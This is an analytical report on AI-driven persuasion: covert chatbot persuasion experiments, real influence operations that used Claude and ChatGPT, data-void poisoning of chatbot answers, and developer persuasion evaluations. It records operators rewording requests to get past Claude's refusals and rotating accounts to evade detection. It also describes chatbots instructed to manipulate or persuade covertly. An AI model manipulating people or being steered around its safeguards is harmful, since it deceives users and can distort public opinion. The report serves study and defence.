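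A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but users might notice. Participants rated even the mild version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Users who suspect bias are also harder to persuade, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics.

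The experiment tested only one way of persuading covertly. Velez and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions but did not train it to persuade, and a reward model like Hackenburg and colleagues' might have selected more persuasive sentences. In other respects, they made persuasion easier than usual. They paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views. The topic also fits into everyday questions about money and work, which made up 4.5 per cent of conversations on the platform, while abortion came up in 0.04 per cent.

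### From the laboratory to the population

The calculation that turned an article's effect on its readers into a change in public opinion works for conversations too. If *E* is the immediate effect on people who have a persuasive conversation, *R* the share of the public who ever have one, and *L* the share of the effect that lasts until it matters, the whole public's average opinion changes by

$$E\times R\times L$$

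In a hypothetical electorate of one million, 2 per cent of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot a month before the vote. Their support for the campaign's candidate rises by 10 points, as in Canada and Poland, and 40 per cent of that increase remains on election day, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' one-month follow-up. The candidate's share of the vote rises by 10 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.08 points, or 800 votes. If all 800 come from a single opponent, the gap between the two changes by 1,600 votes, which would decide only a very close election.

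| Voters who talk to the chatbot | Rise in the candidate's share | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 points | 40 |
| 2% | 0.08 points | 800 |
| 20% | 0.8 points | 8,000 |

The number of people a campaign's chatbot would reach is by far the most uncertain part of estimating its overall effect. Average effects in the experiments mostly lie between 2 and 16 points, and about 15 to 40 per cent of the effect lasts, depending on the delay before it is measured again. The share of the public who would spend ten minutes arguing with the chatbot could be anywhere from almost nothing to a fifth.

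Ordinary chatbot use provides some evidence about how many people political conversations with chatbots could reach. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude. The share of users who discuss elections could be higher, since each user can have many conversations. If every conversation independently had a 0.51 per cent chance of including the subject, 40 per cent of people would discuss it at least once in 100 conversations. The true share is likely to be lower, because the subject probably comes up repeatedly with the same politically engaged users, whose minds are hardest to change.

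The hidden argument's effect of about 1.2 points already accounts for participants who never encountered the argument and for any fading by the end of the eight weeks, so it only has to be multiplied by the share of the public who use the chatbot. If a third of adults did, average opinion would move by 0.4 points, five times as much as in the campaign example. This is probably too high for an election, since voters hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income and would not be paid to chat. Still, a weak effect can change average opinion more than a strong one if it reaches many more people.

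Only the company that runs a popular chatbot, or someone able to change its instructions, could attempt hidden persuasion through it. Restricting which customers may use the model would not prevent this. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers have become more political, since even hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the text.

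## What has been found in real influence operations

Investigators learn about real influence operations from four main kinds of source. A company that runs a language model can see an operator use it to plan a campaign and write posts, but can't track the text once the operator copies it elsewhere. Social media platforms see the accounts and their audience when they take a network down, but often not who wrote the posts. Outside researchers search published articles for traces of the software used to write them. Leaked internal documents can reveal plans, budgets, and the success that staff claimed to their managers.

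Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. By October 2026, OpenAI had exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Nobody can work out from that total how many operations exist. Neither company can monitor people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

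### Rating an operation's reach

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. Its six categories describe how far content travels beyond the operators' own accounts. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation either posts on several platforms without catching on there or spreads between communities on a single platform. In Category Three, content reaches real users on several platforms, and in Category Four, news outlets carry it. In Category Five, prominent people take up the content, and in Category Six, the operation provokes a change of policy or a risk of violence.

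The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes beliefs. An operation might rise to Category Five without having convinced anyone if a senator shared its forged video to mock it, while a network that changed 5,000 minds in a single Facebook group would stay at Category One.

Investigators can also misjudge reach. OpenAI at first put one Russian operation in Category Three because it appeared to have partnerships with media organisations. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) concluded that these partnerships were probably fictional.

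### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models.

| Who was behind it | Main uses of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian speaker working through a radio station in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Four |
| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
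| A Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site, false dossiers | Two |
| Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news stories for videos | Three |
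| A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, profiling people in Iran | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | False human-rights reports, testimony for the United Nations, files on critics | Three |

The operators used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no influence operation that used its more capable Fable or Mythos models. This fits the finding that small models already write persuasive single messages, but it may also be because the newest models had been available for less time.

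Some of these operations fit the forecast that new propagandists would appear once text became cheap to produce. The Bangladeshi operator wrote a program that called Claude to produce 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. It generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator turned the stories into videos for rural supporters who could not read well, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator also rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection.

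The French agency worked on a larger scale, publishing at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It often had Claude rewrite a real news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic thinks the agency sold influence to clients, partly because its sites shared no consistent politics. The sites could still be linked despite the different wording. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, and their shared hosting arrangement led investigators to a single account.

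Much of the work was managing staff and building software rather than writing propaganda. In the Central African Republic, the operator used Claude to draft contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to score employees' articles, and to recommend whom to dismiss. The Turkish company used Claude to build software that kept fake accounts active for a while before using them, similar to what Schroeder and colleagues expected malicious swarms to do. The company's control panel included a setting for how many artificial views each politician should receive. A safeguard that detected only persuasive articles would have missed most of this work.

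Safeguards stopped some requests. Claude refused to name real people as militants in stories meant to provoke the security forces into acting, so the operator in the Central African Republic attributed the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude objected to the political weighting in staff scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept using it.

The case closest to the experiments on conversation involved the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy the activist's style and hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those people did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. An impersonator like this starts with trust that an unfamiliar chatbot would have to build, but Anthropic could not tell whether the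 conversations changed anyone's mind.

Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no real engagement. The widest reach came through state media, which already had listeners and viewers. Anthropic closed several of the other operations before they could build an audience, so the low ratings don't prove that those operations would have failed otherwise.

The ratings are also hard to compare. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, though it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. It put the Mojahedin network in Category Two, even though the group's own outlets broadcast by satellite and shortwave radio.

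### A false think tank and seven false journalists

Operations with much higher ratings used language models less. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America, the first that the company placed in Category Five. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that most of the company's earlier cases were rated One or Two.

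The Russians controlled the Social Research Center, supposedly a research platform on relations between India and Latin America, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They hired people in the region, who apparently did the research without knowing who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees, not ChatGPT, produced most of what the centre published.

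The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a recording of a supposed water-company employee who said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied this.

The operators also claimed to have sent schools in Lima a forged email from the education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Many Poles regard Bandera with hostility. Newspapers in Peru and Poland reported the story, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The hoax needed a believable sender and a divisive subject, but very little text.

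The operators' reports to their superiors gave OpenAI evidence similar to leaked documents, with the usual weakness that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for matching news stories instead of accepting their claims. Such stories can be used to confirm that a hoax spread, but not that opinion of Ukraine fell.

The operators of the Iranian operation in the same report invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles on the conflict between Iran and the United States, and to write emails pitching them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. That is six or seven a month, which one human writer could manage. According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators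 write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

OpenAI put the Iranian articles in Category Four and the same operators' social media comments in Category Two. The operators used the same service for both, so the difference in reach probably has more to do with where the text appeared than with who wrote it. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The French agency in Anthropic's report published about 90 times as many articles on its own sites and reached only Category Two. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across the campaigns OpenAI examined, those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

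Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect this pattern if distribution is the main obstacle. But a model can also help with distribution by making an invented journalist's emails and articles good enough to get past an editor.

Some propagandists still copy text instead of generating it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Its website claimed the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI sampled 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes credited to the wrong author. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site and replies to other users. One of them also used it to write German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine, the EU and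 the German government. The operators may have thought that real scholarship would look more convincing than a model's writing, or they may have found that copying was easier. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

### One site before and after it adopted AI

Lists of cases cannot show what difference a language model made, because nobody knows what the same operators would have done without one. DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, allows a better comparison because it switched to AI partway through its operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023, collected before the operation became public.

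Until September of that year, the site copied articles word for word from other outlets, mainly the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September the wording suddenly became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One article that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other stray notes showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards the US government and used a model to score articles for importance, presumably to decide which ones to use.

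Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the later period with the busier months before that. Including the two slow months would have made the increase look larger.

AI may not have caused all of it, though. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes inside the operation, such as more money or staff. Hamas also attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, and a new war gives a site that recycles news more material.

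DC Weekly could already publish many articles before it used a language model, because copying them took almost no work. The site averaged about 650 articles a week over the whole period. By comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, though creating its posts and invented people took more work than copying articles. The model let DC Weekly publish large amounts of text that did not look copied.

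The model also let the site draw on more sources. It could translate reports from Russian state media, or take an article from Fox News and add the hostility that the original lacked. Wack and colleagues tested whether this had broadened the site's subjects by using software to estimate the mixture of 28 topics in each article. If topic *i* makes up a share $p_i$ of an article, the article's entropy is

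$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

An article entirely about one topic scores 0, and a more even mixture scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which would be like going from a 92–8 split to an 83–17 split if there were only two topics and the score used natural logarithms.

This is a doubtful measure of the site's breadth because it averages the mix of topics within each article. A newspaper would score 0 if each article covered a single topic, even if no two articles covered the same one. The change in sources is better evidence. In a separate analysis, Wack and colleagues found more articles about crime and guns after the switch, even when they controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. They could not tell whether the operators had intended that change.

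To find out whether quality had suffered, the team randomly chose ten articles on the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults. The analysis included 880 participants. Reading an article from either period substantially raised agreement with its main point. The older articles raised agreement slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. The reported significance level implies a 95 per cent interval of about 3.6 points on either side of that difference, so credibility could have changed slightly, but probably not by more than 5 points. Since people had written the older articles, the result is consistent with Goldstein and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 could match professional propagandists among readers who saw the whole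 text.

The operation probably used most of these articles to make the site look like a real newspaper. Among them it planted more than a dozen carefully invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, as did some members of the US Congress. Nobody has shown that the story would have spread less without the machine-written articles around it.

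### Instructions left in the text

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 websites with 2,385 articles from French newspapers. Many of the websites imitated real news organisations. French officials and a private research group had linked the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation.

Icard and colleagues had a language model search the articles for text that belonged in a conversation with a chatbot. It found such text on 50 of the sites. 115 articles contained comments on the writing model's task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. 81 contained a claim to an identity, such as that of an expert with 30 years' experience, and 42 contained leftover pieces of English. Together these make up 9 per cent of the articles. The researchers treat the counts as approximate because they did not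 check the search against human judgements.

One article still contained a ten-point checklist in which the model reported how it had followed its instructions. It had to:

- extract the text of an existing article and rewrite it in French;
- change the wording but keep the substance and the people;
- remove every mention of other media;
- condemn Macron, Ukraine's president and Ukraine's military leaders;
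- stress France's economic problems and speak well of Vladimir Putin;
- add nobody who was not in the original.

According to its output, the model added a criticism of the French economy, which was not mentioned in the original. Another article in the collection blamed Macron's government for worsening an economic crisis by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

Several of these instructions would leave measurable traces if the operators used them widely. Articles that are not allowed to mention other media should contain fewer quotations. On average, 11 per cent of the sentences in the propaganda included a quotation, compared with 32 per cent in the newspapers. Repeatedly rewriting the same material should produce articles that share sentences. Nearly 10 per cent of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 per cent of the newspaper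 articles.

These differences fit the checklist, but careless human propagandists also quote few sources and recycle their work. The stray notes are much stronger evidence that a model wrote at least some of the articles.

To find out which model, the researchers used a test based on rewriting. It assumes that a model asked to rewrite a text will change less if the text came from a model like itself. They measured similarity as

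$$1-\frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

If a rewritten version of a 1,000-character passage differs from the original by 200 edits, the score is 0.8. Investigators already suspected three models based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, two of which had been altered so that they would not refuse requests. As expected, all three changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles when rewriting them. But two Mistral models that nobody had suspected did the same, and one of them showed the largest difference. The test therefore supports the conclusion that a machine wrote the propaganda, but it cannot identify which model.

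If the operators did run Llama on their own machines, no developer could have seen their prompts or closed their accounts. Investigators learned of the instructions only because the operators published them by mistake. More careful operators would have deleted them, and the French sites that showed no instructions may have been part of the same pipeline.

### Propaganda for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists can now reach people through chatbots without persuading an editor or attracting followers. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a false article with no human readers could still influence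 their answers.

This works best in a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Someone who asks whether Russia has captured Kyiv will get an answer based on thousands of news reports. If they ask about a village that no independent journalist has covered, the only pages available may come from Russian state media. Search engines have the same problem, but they show a list of sites, whereas a chatbot may state a claim from one bad source as fact.

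The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, asked two models about contested or false claims that had appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Its study, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), examined 128 answers each from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large.

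| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of answers that repeated it | 28% | 48% |
| Presented it as true, as a share of all answers | 20% | 34% |

The last row matters most to a user, because "repeated" includes answers that also warn the reader. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this reasonable answer as repeating the claim.

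Mistral gave four different kinds of answer when GDI asked the Volnoye question eight times, from saying there was no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, and one unusual question could change the overall percentage by up to 6 points.

GDI also blocked 191 known sites from Claude's searches. This reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. Perhaps other sites had repeated the same claims, or perhaps a model with no good source uses the next one it finds.

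Audits that asked broader questions have found much lower rates. In October 2025, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *HKS Misinformation Review* that chatbots had repeated Russian disinformation in about 5 per cent of their answers. The two results are compatible because GDI deliberately looked for gaps in coverage. If questions about such gaps made up 2 per cent of the questions people asked about the war, and a model answered a third of them falsely, well under 1 per cent of its answers about the war would contain planted claims. Nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask such questions.

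A data void can also open for a few hours around a story that many people ask about. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, the operation behind the French websites.

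NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested several chatbots the next morning. Google's Gemini and AI Overview repeated the accusation, as did Microsoft's Copilot. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards the month before.

NewsGuard's test shows that the chatbots could repeat the lie, but it didn't measure how many voters asked about it or believed the answer. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. The group had spread a similar lie about another Democratic politician, Tim Walz, before the 2024 election, and the chatbots may have picked up a video made for social media. Propagandists benefit either way, but the remedy depends on which happened. Blocking their sites might work if they are publishing articles for chatbots to find, but if chatbots are picking up whatever people are talking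 about, they need to detect when a story is unconfirmed.

### Cheaper production and unmeasured opinion

Language models have made propaganda cheaper to produce. One person can now fabricate news stories in bulk, and a small company can run dozens of news sites in 20 languages. The propaganda site DC Weekly published more after it began using a language model, without becoming noticeably less convincing.

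Reach has not grown in the same way. In The Decoder's account of OpenAI's 2024 report, no operation was rated above Category Two. Two years later, OpenAI reported one operation in Category Four and one in Category Five, but the latter relied mostly on human researchers and old-fashioned hoaxes. OpenAI may also have become better at finding serious operations. As recently as June 2026, it put a Chinese campaign against American data centres in Category One, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*.

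None of the company reports measures whether anyone's opinion changed. The simplest explanation is that there was little change to measure, since posts that almost nobody sees cannot persuade many people. The 2016 Russian campaign on Twitter, which Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite as an example, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

But even a real effect would be very hard to detect in the whole population. The article in the earlier example, which one adult in fifty read, would move average opinion by only 0.06 points. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, a researcher would have to question about 3.9 million people before the campaign and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change. Ordinary news would probably have moved opinion by much more over the same period.

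The lack of evidence is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt large effects than small ones. An operation that moved a whole country by 5 points would probably show up in ordinary polls, even if pollsters didn't know the cause, but one that moved a few thousand voters in a close election would not.

Opinion polls are also the wrong way to measure the effect of some operations. The fake recording about La Paz's water forced a government to respond during a crisis, whether or not many people believed it. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, where the intended audience was a small group of officials.

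Studying the people who saw a campaign would be far more practical than polling everyone. In the example, readers still differ from other people by 3 points after a month, which a survey of about 1,600 readers and 1,600 non-readers could detect. Researchers would need platforms to tell them who saw the posts. They would also need a fair comparison group, since people who follow political accounts differ from those who don't. A platform that suspends an account mid-campaign could provide one by surveying followers who happened to log in shortly before the suspension and others who logged in shortly after.

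## Developers' and outside tests of persuasive capability

Reports on influence operations describe how people have already used a model. Before releasing a model, developers also test how persuasive it is, so that a worrying result can change their plans.

### From a score to a release decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links tests to releases through two levels of ability. The higher one is a capability threshold, at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The lower one is an "alert threshold", which leaves room for the model to improve before the company tests it again. The procedure runs roughly like this:

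1. Staff test a new model before its first public release.
2. If the results stay below the alert threshold, this risk does not hold up the release.
3. If they reach it, experts judge how close the model is to the capability threshold.
4. If the model has reached the capability threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as closer monitoring. It also writes a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
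5. A governance body inside the company decides whether to release the model.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company applied an earlier version of the framework to Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test in which 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read cards with arguments on the same topic. The company had told the chatbot to persuade people and had given it manipulative techniques it could use. On most measures, the chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. The results did not come near the alert threshold, and the company approved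 the release.

Outsiders cannot easily check that decision, because Google DeepMind did not publish the score that would have triggered the alert. Comparing each model with the one before it can also miss gradual change. Suppose 400 people talk to each of two models and about 40 per cent change their minds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the models would extend about 7 points either way. Five new models in a row could each be 3 points more persuasive than the last, a total of 15 points, without the increase showing up in any one comparison. Comparing every model with the same set of cards guards against this.

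### Tests on people

In April 2024 Anthropic published an early test by a developer of how persuasive its models were, with 3,832 participants. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated it again. The 56 claims covered subjects on which few people have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Among both the small and large Anthropic models, each generation was more persuasive than the last. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, were not significantly less persuasive than arguments by people competing for a bonus.

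The control condition was weak because it used arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Participants hardly changed their ratings of these facts, but they might still shift by a point on a question like space ethics, at random or to please the researchers. The comparison between models is more reliable, since any such shift would affect all of them. The most persuasive of Anthropic's four prompts allowed the model to invent facts and sources, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues later found no measurable gain from fabrication in conversation.

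In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. Participants talked to a chatbot about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees states charge their own residents. A control group had no such conversation. The researchers measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, which gives larger numbers than the change in average opinion.

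The first experiment, in August 2025, also included a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The advertisement raised support for the lower fees by 13.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the chatbots. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page. For that issue, the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study to fit the new sample and estimated 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

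The direct comparison therefore relies on one video. People also spent much more time with the chatbots than with the video. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, while an advertisement at normal speaking speed has room for about 75 to 150. A campaign that could hold voters' attention for that long might show them several advertisements, and television reaches people who would never start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

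In the second experiment, in November 2025, the chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. Some had a plain instruction to persuade, and others had Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use information. The table gives the rise in percentage points.

| Model | Both instructions combined | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
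| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are the most persuasive and Grok the least. Claude's lead over Grok looks solid. It was 6 points on the minimum wage, the issue with the most precise estimates, with a standard error of at most about 2. Claude's lead over GPT-5 on the same issue was only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

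The choice of instruction affected the results more than most of the differences between companies' models did. GPT-5 ranked first with the plain instruction and last with the other one, so a developer who tried only the second would have measured about half of its persuasive effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires tests of other dangerous abilities to approximate the most that an attacker could get a model to do. Applying the same standard to persuasion would mean trying many prompts.

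These results also complicate the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts. Instructing the chatbot to use information gave no overall advantage. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the conversations and found that those with more sources and numbers had not changed opinions more. Opinions had changed much more in conversations where the chatbot urged some action, such as signing a petition. The urging may not have caused the change, since a chatbot may suggest a petition only once somebody has started to agree.

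### Rankings and role play

Tests on thousands of people take time and money, so OpenAI used several cheaper ones. Its ChangeMyView test took posts from r/changemyview, the Reddit forum used in the covert Zurich experiment. A model wrote replies to the posts, and human raters scored the persuasiveness of these and of real replies from the forum. The model's percentile is the chance that a random reply it wrote scores higher than a random human one, so 50 means the model and the forum's users are equally persuasive. In late 2024 OpenAI reported percentiles of roughly 80 to 90 for GPT-4o and o1.

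A percentile does not measure the size of the advantage. If every human reply moved readers by 3.0 points and every machine-written one by 3.1, the model would score 100, although the difference would hardly matter to a campaign. The raters also judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed their own minds. As in the Zurich experiment, some of the human replies may have been hasty.

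OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests need no human raters. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from a second model, which plays someone who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the first model tries to steer the conversation so that the second says a secret word without realising that this is the aim. Bozdag et al. (2025) built a similar test, "Persuade Me If You Can", which measures both how well models persuade and how easily they give in.

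Such tests are cheap enough to repeat for every version of a model, but a simulated victim loses nothing by handing over the $100. Anthropic had tried to automate its 2024 experiment and found that models' ratings of persuasiveness matched people's poorly. The company suggested that models might favour their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read.

### A game between a sender and a receiver

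Bayesian persuasion, a formal theory from economics, avoids vague ratings. In this theory, a sender chooses what information a receiver will get, and the receiver makes the decision that looks best given that information. The receiver knows what the sender wants and how the sender produces the information.

Suppose a consultant wants a town council to approve a railway. Everyone agrees that there is a 30 per cent chance that the railway would pay for itself, and the council will approve it only if that chance is at least 50 per cent. The consultant must publish the method of the study and report the result honestly, but can choose how strict the study is. A perfectly accurate study would lead to approval 30 per cent of the time. A more lenient one could pass every railway that would pay and three in seven of those that would not. After a pass, the probability that the railway would pay is

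$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5$$

That is just enough for approval, and the study now gives a pass 60 per cent of the time. The consultant has doubled the chance of approval without lying. If the study were any more lenient, a pass would leave the probability below 50 per cent and the council would always refuse.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models play both sender and receiver. The sender argued for a claim taken from debate websites, r/changemyview or Anthropic's 2024 experiment. The receiver chose one of seven positions on the claim, from strong opposition to strong support, before and after the sender argued for it. The score was the average number of steps the receiver moved.

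| Sender | Receiver | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |

Changing the listener can affect the persuasion score more than changing the persuader. In one round, DeepSeek-R1 was more than six times as persuasive when the listener was Mistral-7B instead of Llama 3.1-8B. Even the small Llama 3.2-3B scored higher with Mistral-7B listening than DeepSeek-R1 did with Llama 3.1-8B listening. A developer could therefore make a model pass or fail almost any fixed threshold by choosing a different listener.

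The link to the theory is also loose. Many of the claims are matters of opinion, with no hidden fact comparable to the railway's profits, and the sender writes an argument instead of committing to a method. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations, and the reviewers generally found the receiver's changes of position reasonable. Nobody measured whether the same arguments would have changed the reviewers' minds.

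The game may be more useful for training than for testing. Cheng and You rewarded Llama 3.2-3B for persuading the Llama receiver, and its three-round score against Mistral, which was not used in the training, rose from 1.34 to 1.67. The experiment did not test whether such gains carry over to people. If they do, someone could train a persuasive model without first paying for tens of thousands of human conversations.

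### Willingness to persuade

A model can be very persuasive and still refuse to help with a particular campaign. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots never refused to argue for their assigned position. In the second, Claude once presented both sides instead. Both topics were ordinary political questions that many people would want a model to help with. Refusal matters more for requests such as recruiting for an extremist group.

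PersuSafety, a set of test tasks by Liu and colleagues, checks whether models reject unethical persuasion and whether outside pressure makes them give in. Before Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This result offers limited reassurance, because much of the text in the influence operations that Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered looked like ordinary news writing and would probably have passed a test for overt harm.

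A model may also manipulate people without being asked to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave every chatbot a hidden goal. They told some to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, and the others not to deceive anyone.

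In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the first kind of chatbot contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent from the second. Yet the two did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though a chatbot may appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting. A developer who counted only manipulative tactics would therefore learn little about how many people a model could sway.

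Simulated users also distorted this measurement, because Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people. A simulation can therefore misrepresent the model's behavior as well as the user's.

Results in one setting did not reliably predict results in another. The chatbots did best on investments and worst on supplements, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less often than written cards did. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The results Google DeepMind published with the release of Gemini 3 Pro came only from people in Britain.

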